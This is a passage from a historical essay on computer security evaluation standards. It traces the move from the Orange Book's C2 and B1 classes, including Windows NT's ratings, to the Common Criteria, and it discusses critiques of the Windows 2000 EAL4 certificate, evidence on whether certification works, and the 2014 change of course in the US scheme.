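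The stand-alone condition was a more serious limit, especially for NT Server, whose main purpose was to provide files and services to other computers. The C2 rating covered how an isolated server separated users who logged in at its own keyboard, but not passwords crossing the network or requests from other machines.

Microsoft had limited the scope of the evaluation partly to save time. Its support article *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT*, written before the rating, says that Microsoft left out certain components to reduce the NSA's workload, not because they would fail. Microsoft also thought that NT's networking might not need a Red Book evaluation. Leaving out a component can be legitimate if it lies outside the trusted computing base. NT's support for older Windows programs could be left out on those grounds, as an ordinary application. But networking was one of the main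 reasons to buy a server, so leaving it out made the rating much less useful to customers.

### What buyers took C2 to mean

The Defense Information Systems Agency, which ran networks for the military, had approved installations of Windows NT. When GCN asked the agency's chief information officer, Sarah Jane League, about the floppy-drive problem, she answered, "We look to NSA for authority on these matters." She added that the NSA had just certified NT as a C2 system.

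League reasonably relied on the NSA, but in saying "certified" she conflated two separate decisions. The NCSC evaluated a product in a stated configuration. Certification was an examination of a particular installation, including its users, building and connections, after which the responsible official decided whether to accept the risk. The Red Book warned that a product rating was not approval for use in any specific setting.

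Microsoft's technical documents drew the same distinction. *Evaluation versus Certification* explains that a university computing lab might block floppy disks to keep out viruses, while a Top Secret laboratory might need fibre-optic cables to prevent electronic emissions. It adds that a good certification plan covers everything from backups to the Marine guards at the front door. *C2 Evaluation* says that a rating shows the security a product can provide "when properly configured and used".

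Buyers were more likely to see the short version. Lent (1995) wrote in the trade press article *C2 Certification* that NT could now make inroads into the federal market. She also cited a survey that found NT at 23 percent of federal sites, which suggests that C2 helped sales but that many agencies had adopted NT without waiting for the rating.

### The networked evaluation of Windows NT 4.0

The next C2 rating did include networking. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* reports that evaluators examined NT 4.0 servers and workstations in six roles, both stand-alone and connected over TCP/IP, the internet's communication rules. The government announced the result on 2 December 1999. The rating applied to the service pack then on sale, which was unusual, and an NSA official welcomed this.

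Microsoft replaced NT 4.0 with Windows 2000 in February 2000, less than three months after the rating was announced. NT 4.0 had been released in 1996, so for most of its time as Microsoft's newest business system it had no C2 rating for networked use.

Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2* gives the evaluated configuration:

- either edition of NT 4.0, Server or Workstation, updated with Service Pack 6a and a single further security patch;
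- Compaq ProLiant 5100, 6500, 7000 or 8000 computers, with one or more processors;
- one of the six roles that the evaluators had examined.

A customer who ran identical software on another manufacturer's computer was outside this configuration, as was one who installed a later security patch. Suppose someone discovered a flaw in NT in March 2000 and Microsoft released a fix in April. An administrator could then keep the rated configuration only by leaving the flaw unfixed. A careful official could still approve the patched system, but would be relying on local judgement as well as the evaluation.

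The precise list was still useful because buyers could learn from it exactly what evaluators had examined, which they could not learn from a vendor's general claim of "C2 security". An unlisted system was not necessarily insecure. But few offices could keep every machine to the list while updating software and replacing hardware.

Microsoft gave such limits less attention in its marketing. In April 1999 NT 4.0 with Service Pack 3 had received a European rating, E3/F-C2, which the company regarded as roughly equal to C2. Microsoft's *ITSEC Rating Confirms Security of Windows NT 4.0* (1999) called this the highest evaluation widely thought possible for a general-purpose operating system, and recommended NT to banks, hospitals and the military. But two general-purpose systems had already received ratings above C2, first B2 for Multics and then, in 1990, B1 for IBM's MVS/ESA.

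### Whether the principles extended to networks and databases

Schaefer, who had helped write the Orange Book, and several colleagues opposed publishing its extensions to networks (the Red Book) and databases, arguing that researchers knew far less about building multilevel networks and databases than about building a single secure operating system. Experts at a 1979 Air Force study had already disagreed about whether anyone could verify the security of a system assembled from separate parts, and Schaefer still considered the question open decades later. In 1989 he and two co-authors published what he calls a "somewhat disguised" counterexample to an A1 network design that complied with the Red Book.

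The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991), a chapter of *Computers at Risk*, also found that designers had less experience with secure distributed systems. It recommended that independent experts review such designs before mistakes became too expensive to correct.

Two products support the more optimistic view. Blacker and a network processor from Gemini Computers, where Schell worked when he served on the Red Book's working group, both reached A1. Gemini's rating covered a component that handled mandatory access control. These cases show that a reference monitor can work across a network when the designers control every trusted part and plan the connections in advance. But an organisation can't connect several rated machines and trust the result, partly because of the cascading problem.

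There is less evidence on databases. Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 received a C2 rating, but C2 doesn't require classification labels, so the rating doesn't show whether the rules for multilevel security work in a database. At the 1979 study, one critic called Schaefer's own multilevel design, and others like it, a "strait-jacket" because the label rules prevented so much of what people wanted a database to do.

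Rothke (2001) argued in *The Orange Book Is Dead, Long Live the Common Criteria?* that a standard designed for stand-alone systems "was doomed by the advent of client-server computing", in which personal computers rely on shared servers. This is too strong as a technical claim, since evaluators did eventually rate NT 4.0 on a network, but it is more convincing as a claim about timing. Blacker was rated seven years after its development began, and NT 4.0 received its networked rating just before it was replaced.

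Johnson and De Vilbiss wrote in 1994 that the Red Book provided only part of the guidance needed for complex connected systems. Developers had gained some experience from pilot projects but still lacked guidance on applying the Orange Book to systems that kept changing. The NCSC had promised to revise the Red Book after a trial period, but Johnson and De Vilbiss were still citing the 1987 edition in 1994.

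## How the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book

The Red Book extended the Orange Book's classes to networks but kept their main feature, a single ordered scale that rates functionality and assurance together. The Orange Book's drafters had argued over that scale before the first public draft came out in May 1982. The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book, is closer to the alternative they rejected.

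### The 1982 dispute

Anne-Marie Claybrook of MITRE proposed in a report that developers pick requirements from separate lists for policy, mechanisms and assurance, to suit the application. Schaefer, who arrived at the NCSC that April during the argument, recalls that this "Chinese-Menu" approach had many strong supporters. They argued, for example, that a multilevel system that only processes transactions, at a site that allows no remote users, need not meet every requirement of Nibaldi's level 4.

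They also had a precedent in the work of a 1978 panel under Ted Lee, which Nibaldi had built on. The panel used eight separate measures, four for assurance and four for protection, and did not combine them into one strict ranking.

Schell wanted to keep Nibaldi's short, ordered list of levels. After years around military purchasing, he argued that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but not how to judge which of several technical designs best fits an application. With an ordered scale, an officer buying for a site where remote users share data classified from Confidential to Top Secret could look up the minimum class and accept any listed product at that class or above.

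Schell's argument settled the matter, and the drafters then tried to keep the scale from being weakened later. Dan Edwards gave the classes two-character names modelled on bond ratings, so that nobody could insert a class weaker than the lowest one in each division. When the NCSC circulated the text to make it a department-wide standard, one agency still insisted on a new class, C3.

Buyers did not use the scale as Schell had expected. Schaefer remembers many contracts that demanded an A1 product for closed sites where nearly every user was cleared for nearly everything and B1 would have been enough. At least one contract asked for A2, the class that the drafters had dropped, so that the system would not become obsolete. NCSC staff ended up persuading customers to ask for lower classes. Schaefer admits that the drafters never thought to ask experienced procurement officers to review their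 wording, although the officers' needs had decided the argument. He still thinks the fixed classes were the right choice.

### What a single scale could not express

Suppose a company builds a small box that lets data flow from an unclassified network to a Secret one but not back. The box has a few hundred lines of code, and the company has proved all of them correct. It has no user accounts or files, so it has no passwords or access lists. Class C1 requires both, so the box gets a D, the same rating as a product with no security. KVM/370 would have received a D for a similar reason.

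The Orange Book also had no rating for products that exceeded A1, its highest level. The National Research Council pointed out in 1991 that LOCK aimed for features and assurance beyond A1 but could get no credit for them. A commercial vendor would have been unable to prove the extra security through an evaluation, and buyers would have had no way to ask for it.

The NCSC defended the scale's emphasis on secrecy by saying that integrity and reliable service were still research topics without formal models. The council's committee found this inconsistent, because the Orange Book did not require a formal policy model below B2, and most rated systems in commercial use were below B2.

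The committee also made a good case for fixed combinations, which it called "bundled" criteria. Evaluators who see many products in one class learn from each and work faster on the next. Vendors can spread their costs over more customers when most buyers want the same few ratings. Fixed classes also rule out foolish combinations, such as elaborate access controls with no audit trail.

But bundled criteria are hard to change when technology does. When the committee was writing, the NCSC had not evaluated any of its rated computers with network software, although many would end up on networks. Adding that software voided the rating and brought in unexamined code that security depended on. The committee recommended criteria that were "somewhat unbundled", with optional guidelines to help inexperienced buyers avoid bad combinations.

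### The European, Canadian and draft federal criteria

The committee's model was the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC), which France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had circulated as a draft in 1990. Germany had been rating features and assurance on separate scales. Britain had gone further by giving vendors a language for stating their own security claims. ITSEC combined the two approaches, and its draft gave each product separate ratings for features (F) and assurance (E).

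| Orange Book class | Nearest ITSEC features | Nearest ITSEC assurance | What the assurance level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | F1 | E1 | Testing |
| C2 | F2 | E2 | Control of versions and distribution |
| B1 | F3 | E3 | Access to the detailed design and source code |
| B2 | F4 | E4 | Rigorous analysis of vulnerabilities |
| B3 | F5 | E5 | Demonstrated match between design and source code |
| A1 | F5 | E6 | Formal models and descriptions, and proof that they correspond |

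The table shows only the combinations that resemble an Orange Book class. A vendor could also pair F2 with E3, for C2's features with roughly B1's assurance. Windows NT 4.0 received that combination in 1999, under the name E3/F-C2. Five further sets of features, F6 to F10, covered integrity, availability and network security, and a product could in principle claim any of them in addition. With 5 basic feature levels, 6 assurance levels and $2^5 = 32$ ways to choose the extras, that makes

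$5 \times 6 \times 32 = 960$

possible ratings, compared with six Orange Book classes above D. The council's committee liked the separation but worried that so many combinations would confuse buyers. It also noted that ITSEC did not require vendors to isolate the security-relevant code in a trusted computing base, which makes a system harder to evaluate.

Another weakness of F6 to F10 was that a product got no credit for integrity unless it met the whole set of integrity requirements. Canada's draft criteria moved towards separate grades for integrity and availability, like those for secrecy. The European Commission published ITSEC in 1991 and Canada published its criteria in early 1993, according to *Common Criteria* (1998), a bulletin from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US civilian standards agency.

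The United States prepared its own replacement at the same time. NIST and NSA's *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security*, a draft dated December 1992 and published in early 1993, was meant to become a federal standard in place of the Orange Book, but it never did. According to the *Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings*, about 128 people met to discuss the draft, and the two agencies announced there that they would instead join Canada and the Europeans in writing a common set of criteria. Mario Tinto, who had helped draft the Orange Book, was the NSA's member of the new editorial board.

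### The trade reason for a common standard

The NCSC interpreted its charter as covering only American vendors. Lipner writes that other countries responded by creating their own schemes, so companies that sold computers in both the United States and Europe had to go through one evaluation with the NCSC and another in Europe.

Each evaluation cost money, delayed sales, and required vendors to show foreign evaluators design details that many regarded as trade secrets. The big American manufacturers earned a large part of their revenue abroad, so they had the most to lose as national criteria multiplied. The National Research Council feared that governments might use security ratings as trade barriers.

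Translating ratings from one scheme to another was a partial solution. In April 1996 NIST advised federal agencies that C2 was an acceptable minimum where the threat was low, and that the Canadian and European criteria had similar requirements. NIST conceded that full equivalence was hard to establish. Evaluators under different schemes can apply similarly worded requirements with different rigor.

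Limited trust between governments also restricted which foreign ratings they would accept. NCSC and NSA staff told the council's committee that accepting foreign ratings might be feasible at B1 and below, but not for the systems that would keep several levels of classified data apart. The recognition arrangement that governments signed in 2000 similarly covered certificates only up to the fourth of the Common Criteria's seven assurance levels, which people usually compare with B1.

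### How the Common Criteria is built

The seven organisations behind the North American and European criteria pooled their work in June 1993. The standard they produced provides two catalogues of requirements and a procedure for combining them, rather than fixed classes of product.

The catalogue of functional requirements covers what a product does, and the catalogue of assurance requirements covers the evidence that it does so. Both divide broad classes into narrower families, and families into single components. In NIST's example from the functional catalogue, the class is identification and authentication, the family is user authentication, and the component is unforgeable user authentication. Authors may write their own requirements, but NIST warned that other countries might then be less willing to accept the evaluation results.

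Buyers or vendors can combine components into a protection profile for a type of product. The profile describes the product type, the setting in which it will be used, the threats and the security objectives, and then lists the requirements. It must also include a rationale showing that a product meeting the requirements would achieve the objectives. A profile doesn't specify a particular product, so any vendor can build to it.

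The vendor then writes a security target for its own product. This document follows the same outline and adds a summary of how the product meets each requirement. Evaluators test the product against the vendor's claims in the security target.

Both documents normally name an evaluation assurance level (EAL), a ready-made package of assurance requirements. The levels range from EAL1, which mainly requires tests of the product's functions, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. NIST described levels 2 to 7 as generally equivalent to the assurance in classes C2 to A1, but advised caution because no exact mapping exists. The six levels can't match the five classes one to one.

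Under the Common Criteria, accredited independent laboratories rather than government teams examine products, and a government authority reviews their work before issuing a certificate. In the United States, NIST and the NSA set up the National Information Assurance Partnership as a joint authority.

### A firewall as an example

A firewall is a device that controls which traffic may pass between two networks. Suppose a group of banks wants firewalls that let outsiders reach only a bank's public web server. They start with the threats and choose a requirement to counter each one.

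| Threat | Functional requirement | Orange Book counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider connects to an internal computer | Check the source, destination and service of all traffic, and block whatever the rules do not permit | None |
| An outsider forges an internal address | Block traffic that arrives from outside with an inside address | None |
| An outsider changes the rules | Make administrators log in before they can do anything else | Passwords (C1) |
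| Nobody notices repeated attacks | Record each blocked attempt with its time and source | Audit trail, though for users' actions (C2) |
| A message carries leftover data from an earlier message | Clear memory before using it again | Object reuse (C2) |

The last column shows that a firewall's two main jobs have no counterpart in the Orange Book, which is why it had no natural class for a firewall. The people whose traffic a firewall filters have no accounts or files on it, so C1's rule that users control access to their own files doesn't apply. Internet traffic carries no classification labels, so the B classes don't fit either. A vendor could have added user accounts and files to the firewall to earn a C2 rating, but the rating would have covered those additions and not the filtering. The Red Book allowed ratings for single components, but only for access control, identification and audit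 as the Orange Book defined them.

The Common Criteria lets the banks take the rule on leftover data from C2 without the rest of the class. They would then proceed as follows:

1. They state their assumptions, for example that the firewall stands in a locked room and that all traffic between the networks passes through it. If an employee connects a modem behind it, the assumption fails and the certificate doesn't cover what follows.
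2. They choose an assurance level, perhaps EAL2. A higher level would give them more confidence, but it would also cost the vendor more and delay the product.
3. They send the profile to a laboratory, which checks that it is complete and consistent, and they then publish it.
4. A vendor builds a firewall and writes a security target that claims compliance with the profile.
5. A laboratory evaluates the security target first, then tests the firewall and examines its documents.
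6. The national authority reviews the laboratory's work, issues a certificate and adds the firewall to a public list.
7. Other countries in the recognition arrangement accept the certificate without evaluating the firewall again.

The same method works for products that are even less like a mainframe. Schneier (2001), in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, mentions a profile for smart cards that would require resistance to cloning and physical reverse engineering, neither of which threatened an operating system on a guarded mainframe.

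### C2 and B1 as protection profiles

Vendors had invested heavily in C2 and B1 products, and governments did not want to waste that work. In October 1999 the NSA published two protection profiles that restated the C2 and B1 requirements in the language of the Common Criteria. The Controlled Access Protection Profile carried over C2's features, including the object reuse rule that had troubled IBM. The profile called this rule "residual information protection". The Labeled Security Protection Profile added B1's label-based controls.

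The new C2 and B1 profiles both required EAL3, so they differed only in their features. In the Orange Book, B1 had also required more assurance than C2. Under the new system, a customer who wanted stronger evidence could ask for a higher assurance level with either set of features. If a vendor was willing, the customer could get C2's features at EAL5, a combination that no Orange Book class offered.

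Faigin observes in *Musings on a Book of Orange* that the Orange Book's classes were what people would now call packages or profiles. They were well thought out but worked badly for other kinds of product. Under the Common Criteria, they were two profiles among many and no longer served as the model for firewalls or smart cards.

### When the change happened

Writers give different years for the Orange Book's replacement, partly because the Common Criteria went through several stages and partly because some of the dates are wrong.

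| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | Version 1.0 is ready for comment and trial evaluations |
| April–May 1998 | The project completes and publishes version 2.0 |
| 5 October 1998 | The first governments sign the recognition arrangement |
| 26 October 1998 | A committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopts version 2.0 as a final draft |
| 1999 | The text becomes International Standard 15408 |
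| 24 October 2002 | The Department of Defense cancels the Orange Book |

The Common Criteria came out in a trial version in 1996 and became an international standard in 1999. According to NIST's bulletin, the project completed version 2.0 in April 1998, while *CC Documentation*, a page from the American evaluation scheme, lists it as published in May. Both dates can be correct, since one is for completion and the other for publication. The date of the ISO committee's vote comes from IEEE's *Common Criteria News*.

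Lipner dates the signing to a 1999 conference, but NIST's November 1998 bulletin describes it as already done. Route Fifty's *U.S., four nations agree on security evaluation criteria* (1998) reported it at the time and named Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST counted six signatories out of seven partners because two American agencies took part. The seventh partner, the Netherlands, did not sign.

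TechTarget's *Building a secure operating system with Roger R. Schell* (2017) says the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book in 2005. That date probably comes from the second edition of the ISO standard, published that year. By then the Orange Book had been out of force for about three years.

The American programme had moved to the Common Criteria before the Department of Defense cancelled the Orange Book. *Frequently Asked Questions (V4)*, which the programme had issued by 1999, states that the programme could not start new evaluations against the Orange Book, though some were still under way. The C2 rating for Windows NT 4.0 in December 1999 must have come from one of these.

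The Department of Defense formally canceled the Orange Book in *Information Assurance (IA)* (2002), a directive on protecting its information systems. The directive's list of references marks the December 1985 standard "hereby canceled", along with two other documents. The standard had been in force for almost 17 years. Nextgov's *DOD operating under IA directive* (2003) quotes a department spokesperson on two reasons for the new policy, neither of which the Orange Book had been written to address. The department increasingly depended on interconnected systems, particularly networks of desktop computers, and it was concerned about information that was sensitive but unclassified.

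### Whether free choice lets vendors claim too little

Claybrook's critics had said in 1982 that free choice would only cause confusion. In a hypothetical case, one firewall vendor knows that its product handles forged addresses badly, so it leaves that threat out of its security target. The laboratory confirms the remaining claims, and the product earns an EAL4 certificate. A competitor claims protection against all five threats in the table above and earns an EAL2. A buyer who compares only the numbers will choose the first firewall. The laboratory checks that the first vendor's security target is complete, but only against the threats the vendor listed.

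Schaefer thinks the "roll your own if you don't like what's there" approach is harmful. He grants that a profile settles questions of interpretation before an evaluation starts, which might have spared Orange Book vendors months of waiting. But he expects a huge number of slightly different policies that even sophisticated customers will struggle to compare.

Defenders of the Common Criteria can answer that buyers decide how much a vendor must claim. If the banks insist on their own profile, a vendor whose claims leave out forged addresses does not comply and loses the sale. Defenders can also point out that the Orange Book's fixed classes had not prevented misreading or narrow claims. The National Research Council heard users say that a whole network of machines from different vendors "needed to be B1", as if a product rating could apply to a network. Microsoft had earned a C2 rating for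 Windows NT 3.5 with networking left out of the evaluation.

This answer is convincing for buyers who can write a profile and have enough purchasing power to enforce it. Schneier says that Visa was adapting the Common Criteria to its own needs in 2001, but that nobody else could use its work. He doubts that any standard can be both general and specific. A general standard lacks the detail an administrator needs to configure a particular firewall, while an exact guide to one version of Linux might be obsolete within weeks.

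NIST called compliance with a profile "definitely preferable", but the standard does not require it. Schell had in mind a procurement officer who can't compare designs. Such an officer probably can't tell a strong profile from a weak one or notice what a security target omits, and so needs an expert to choose a sensible combination of requirements for each type of product and revise it as products change. The Orange Book provided such a combination for one type of product, the shared operating system, but it proved very hard to revise.

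## What Common Criteria certificates have and have not shown

The final report on Windows 2000 from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the joint authority of NIST and the NSA, is dated 25 October 2002, the day after the Department of Defense cancelled the Orange Book. Windows 2000 had passed at EAL4, the highest level that other governments had agreed to recognise, and the profile behind its certificate rewrote the Orange Book's C2 requirements for the Common Criteria. Windows 2000 is therefore a fair test of whether the more flexible standard aged better than the old one.

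### The Windows 2000 certificate

Microsoft hired a commercial laboratory, Science Applications International Corporation, to do the evaluation. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the laboratory installed the system in five set-ups, from a stand-alone workstation to a domain controller, which manages a network's accounts. It ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on each and wrote its own tests where it thought Microsoft's were missing or inadequate.

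For the evaluation, people outside Microsoft read the design documents and confirmed that logins, access lists, audit logs and the clearing of reused storage worked as described. The evaluation included networking, which Microsoft had left out of the first C2 rating for Windows NT. The evaluators also confirmed that Microsoft had a systematic procedure for dealing with reported flaws, which EAL4 alone did not require.

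The profile limited what all this meant. NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) was for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against accidental or casual breaches. It expressly did not cover determined attacks by hostile and well-funded opponents. It also assumed that:

- administrators are competent and never careless or hostile;
- users cooperate with each other in a benign environment;
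- every other system that the computer communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security policy;
- the computers and their connections to other devices are inside a building with controlled access.

An office violated the third assumption as soon as it connected Windows 2000 to the internet. Common Criteria profiles normally start from a list of threats, but this one listed none. The NSA took its requirements from policies in a Department of Defense manual on "resource sharing" computers, the kind of machine the Orange Book was written for.

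NIAP also had to rule on two requirements that Windows 2000 did not meet on a strict reading. The profile listed two ways to manage an audit log: recording everything and searching it later, or choosing in advance what to record. Windows 2000 offered only the first. NIAP decided that the profile was meant to require only one of the two, since the standard's format had no way to write "or". The profile also required tests that the underlying hardware behaved as the software assumed. Microsoft and the laboratory argued that the hardware was part of the evaluated product, so there was nothing underneath to test, and NIAP eventually agreed.

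The first ruling is reasonable, but the second is odd because including more in the evaluation removed a check. Both rulings relaxed a requirement, whereas Schaefer had complained that interpretations of the Orange Book always seemed to add requirements.

### Shapiro's criticism

The best-known attack on the certificate is *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, by Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on operating system security at Johns Hopkins University. Shapiro argues that an assurance level means nothing without the profile. In his example, a program that reliably paints the screen red can earn EAL4 and still be useless to a customer who needs the screen painted black. He translates the profile's assumptions for ordinary users as "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail", and tells them not to install software from anyone they don't trust completely.

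Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, conceded that no more complete operating system profile was available as a standard, and that commercial versions of Unix were no better in this respect. The profile describes the risk it addresses as "moderate". Shapiro advised people to read that as "low", because the term dated from a time when computers were not routinely connected to the internet.

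His second criticism was that EAL4 means little. He compared it to an audit in which the accountant checks that the paperwork is complete but never checks the numbers, and said that evaluators did not have to examine the software at all. Microsoft (2002), by contrast, publicly credited the laboratory with "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level". The standard's requirements for EAL4 fell between these two accounts. Evaluators had to examine a sample of the source code that implemented the security functions and look for weaknesses that an attacker with limited skill and resources could exploit.

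Shapiro was also less dismissive in his mailing-list post, where he called the gap between EAL3 and EAL4 significant because evaluators really examine the design only at EAL4. In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, a reply to the article, Jarvis (2004) wrote that people often overstate what an assurance level shows about a product's security. That is a fair defence of the standard, but it supports Shapiro's first point, since Microsoft's announcement encouraged that mistake.

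The certificate also became less useful as people discovered new flaws in Windows. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* specifies that the certificate covered Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further fix. In July 2003 Microsoft fixed a flaw in a Windows networking service, and in August the Blaster worm used that flaw to spread between computers that did not have the fix. An office that kept exactly to the certified versions would not have installed it. The worm did not prove the certificate wrong, because attacks from the internet were outside the certificate's assumptions, but it did show that users could learn little from the certificate about the attacks they faced.

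sec-certs, a database that researchers compiled from certification documents, lists the certificate as valid until September 2012. Microsoft had stopped issuing security fixes for Windows 2000 in July 2010, and the profile had expired even earlier, in December 2009, according to sec-certs' *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d*.

### Evidence on whether certification helps

One certificate can't show whether evaluation generally makes products safer. Richard Smith, a veteran of the LOCK project, twice collected official records to see what evaluation schemes had produced. In *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations*, he counted 242 evaluations on American, British and Australian lists between 1984 and 1999. The average rose from 3 a year in the 1980s to more than 10 from 1990 and 30 from 1994.

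Most of the growth came under the European criteria, ITSEC, which let vendors state their own claims. In the 1990s operating systems accounted for about 8 evaluations a year and other products, such as firewalls, for about 14. Flexible criteria therefore attracted more products and more kinds of product, as their supporters had promised. Smith gives lower cost as another reason for the growth. A vendor estimated that a B1 evaluation had cost $2.5 million, while a roughly comparable ITSEC or Common Criteria evaluation cost about $1 million.

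Smith's second survey covered 860 evaluations from 1984 to 2005. Jackson (2007) reports in *The Common Criteria* that the yearly number of evaluations nearly doubled from 129 in 2004 to 240 in 2006, but that many vendors did not come back. Only 30 percent had ever had more than one product evaluated, and 49 percent of participating vendors appeared to have dropped out since 2002, even after Smith allowed for mergers and bankruptcies. Some may have had no new version ready, since the period was short and a typical evaluation took two years. Smith thought many vendors did not find the return worth the typical cost of $250,000. American agencies were supposed to buy evaluated products, but he found that they could avoid the rule fairly easily.

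Smith told Jackson that evaluation produces more secure products, and that the system "isn't good, but it's better than nothing". His surveys can't confirm that evaluation makes products more secure, because they count evaluations, not flaws or attacks. *Computer Security Product Evaluations*, on his website Cryptosmith, calls certification due diligence that does not guarantee safety. It cites a group of encrypted USB drives in which researchers found the same fatal flaw in 2009, although all of them had passed a different government scheme, FIPS 140.

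Jean Schaffer, speaking for the partnership between NIST and the NSA that ran the American scheme, told a conference that evaluation had removed exploitable flaws from 30 percent of the products tested and had added or extended security features in about 40 percent. If those figures are right, evaluation improved many products, but they came from the scheme itself and don't show how many flaws remained or how many the vendors would have found anyway. She also said that every product evaluated up to then had been approved, so a certificate did little to separate good products from bad ones. The high pass rate doesn't prove that the evaluators were lenient, because a vendor can fix problems during an evaluation.

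The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the scheme in 2006. FCW's *GAO* (2006) reported that the auditors criticised NIAP for providing no metrics or evidence that the Common Criteria improved security. They also found that evaluation took so long that agencies often couldn't find the products they needed on the list, or found only older versions. Buyers had made the same complaint about the Orange Book. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) described vendors who thought the process too expensive and security specialists who called it a paperwork drill. Both groups agreed that it had not made the software on government systems more secure.

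More recent work uses the certificates as data. The sec-certs software reads tens of thousands of certification documents and matches products to the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. In the resulting data, some of the standard's requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is better evidence than earlier studies had, but it is still a correlation. Products that meet demanding requirements tend to be small and specialised, so they have less code that could contain flaws, and fewer outsiders may be looking for those flaws. A convincing test would compare certified products with similar uncertified ones that attract as much attention from attackers.

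### Who pays the laboratory and who bears the loss

In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, Ross Anderson (2008) attributes the weak results mainly to incentives. One party usually pays for protection while another suffers when it fails, and evaluation is supposed to reassure the second party. The evaluation's value therefore depends on who employs the evaluator. The table lists four arrangements he describes.

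| Scheme | Who pays the evaluator | Who relies on the result | Effect on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' tests of locks and alarms | The insurer | The insurer | Has no reason to pass a weak product, but may be slow to respond to new attacks |
| Independent checks on nuclear weapon and NASA software | The government | The government | Competes with the developer and earns more by finding more bugs |
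| Orange Book | The government | The government | Has no reason to favour the vendor, but also little reason to hurry |
| Common Criteria | The vendor | Buyers, and often their customers | May lose business by being strict |

ITSEC had made vendors pay for evaluations, to save public money and encourage competition. Anderson calls this "a pernicious innovation", because a vendor can choose the laboratory that asks the fewest questions. Governments license the laboratories and can withdraw a licence, but he saw no practical way for an outsider with solid evidence of incompetence to get a laboratory removed.

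In one of several cases he gives, French officials wanted approval for an electronic tachograph, a device that records truck drivers' hours on a smart card. They wrote a relaxed profile and sent it to a British laboratory that specialised in army software and knew nothing about smart cards. The British government opposed the profile but did not challenge the result, because doing so would have undermined confidence in the Common Criteria.

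In 2007 Anderson and his colleagues found that certified payment terminals, on which shoppers type their card PINs, were not secure. Visa refused to withdraw its certification. The British authorities said the matter was not their problem because the evaluation had not been registered with them, and that vendors could keep calling the terminals "evaluated" as long as they did not say "certified". The vendor had paid for the evaluation and the bank relied on it, but customers had no say in it and bore the loss if the bank blamed them for a fraud.

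Smith's first survey supports part of this argument. He found that vendors chose the criteria and laboratories with the lowest costs. Early American quotes for Common Criteria work were two to three times as high as British ones, and since 1996 fewer than a quarter of all evaluations had taken place in the United States. But a laboratory that charges less is not necessarily lax. Anderson also admits that his cases lean towards failures, because people usually call him in after something has gone wrong. He goes too far when he says that Windows certificates typically cover a workstation with no network connection, because the Windows 2000 evaluation tested domain controllers and networked servers.

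Better incentives would not have solved everything. Anderson uses a simple model to show why testing a large system gives little protection. Suppose an operating system has a million bugs, and a tester would need on average a billion hours to find any particular one. In $t$ hours of testing, the expected number of bugs found is

$1{,}000{,}000 \times \dfrac{t}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \dfrac{t}{1000}.$

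Suppose a product has 1 million bugs, and an attacker who spends 1,000 hours a year finds one of them. At the same rate, a defender who spends 10 million hours finds 10,000 bugs, or 1 percent of the total, and so has a 99 percent chance of missing the attacker's bug. A laboratory with ten people working for a year would spend about 20,000 hours and find about 20 bugs, so its chance of finding the attacker's bug would be 0.002 percent.

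Real flaws are less random than those in this model. Many belong to a few common types, and a change to the programming tools can remove a whole type at once. But the model shows why even an honest and thorough laboratory can do little to secure a product as large as Windows by looking for flaws one at a time. Anderson advises relying for protection on components simple enough to verify.

### The American change of course

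According to Lipner, evaluation under the Common Criteria was for its first few years much like evaluation under the Orange Book, with extensive design documents and frequent interpretations of the criteria. An industry of independent firms and researchers looking for security flaws had grown up in the late 1990s, and the flaws they found made clear that evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. By 2005 some national schemes were questioning the process. After considering alternatives, the Common Criteria members concluded that the detailed examinations and the design documents vendors had to supply for them had brought no benefit.

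Lipner's career may have influenced his account. He had managed Microsoft's programme for secure development, which competed with government evaluation as a way of improving software, and Microsoft had paid for many evaluations. But Faigin, who came from the evaluation side, was just as critical of documents written after the fact. The members' conclusion applies to those documents and doesn't show that studying a design is useless, since the evaluators of Multics and SCOMP had found real problems that way.

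On 17 March 2014, the American scheme stated that broad evaluation of general-purpose operating systems did not provide enough security benefit to justify its cost. Such evaluations had been the Orange Book's main purpose. From then on, the scheme would test only specific operating system features against tightly written requirements. That year, the governments in the recognition arrangement also lowered the highest level they would recognise from EAL4 to EAL2, except for certificates based on profiles they had written together, which they would recognise fully.

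The new profiles state what a feature must do and how the laboratory must test it. For example, the current American profile for operating systems requires a defence called address space layout randomisation. The system loads each program at unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker who finds a flaw doesn't know where to aim. The laboratory tests this as follows:

1. It picks three programs that come with the system, including the web browser and the mail program if there are any.
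2. It starts each program on two copies of the system that run on identical hardware.
3. It compares the places in memory that each program occupies on the two machines. None of them should match. If only one of the three programs has a match, which can happen by chance, the laboratory repeats the test with that program, and the places must differ the second time.

Two competent laboratories should get the same result, which was never certain when evaluators had to judge a design. The test is quick, the vendor knows about it in advance, and a lenient laboratory has less room to help its client. The new profiles also require a product to meet all of their mandatory requirements, so a vendor can't choose its own threats by, for example, leaving forged addresses out of a firewall's security target. In *Musings on a Book of Orange*, Faigin sees this as a partial return to the Orange Book's fixed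 bundles of requirements.

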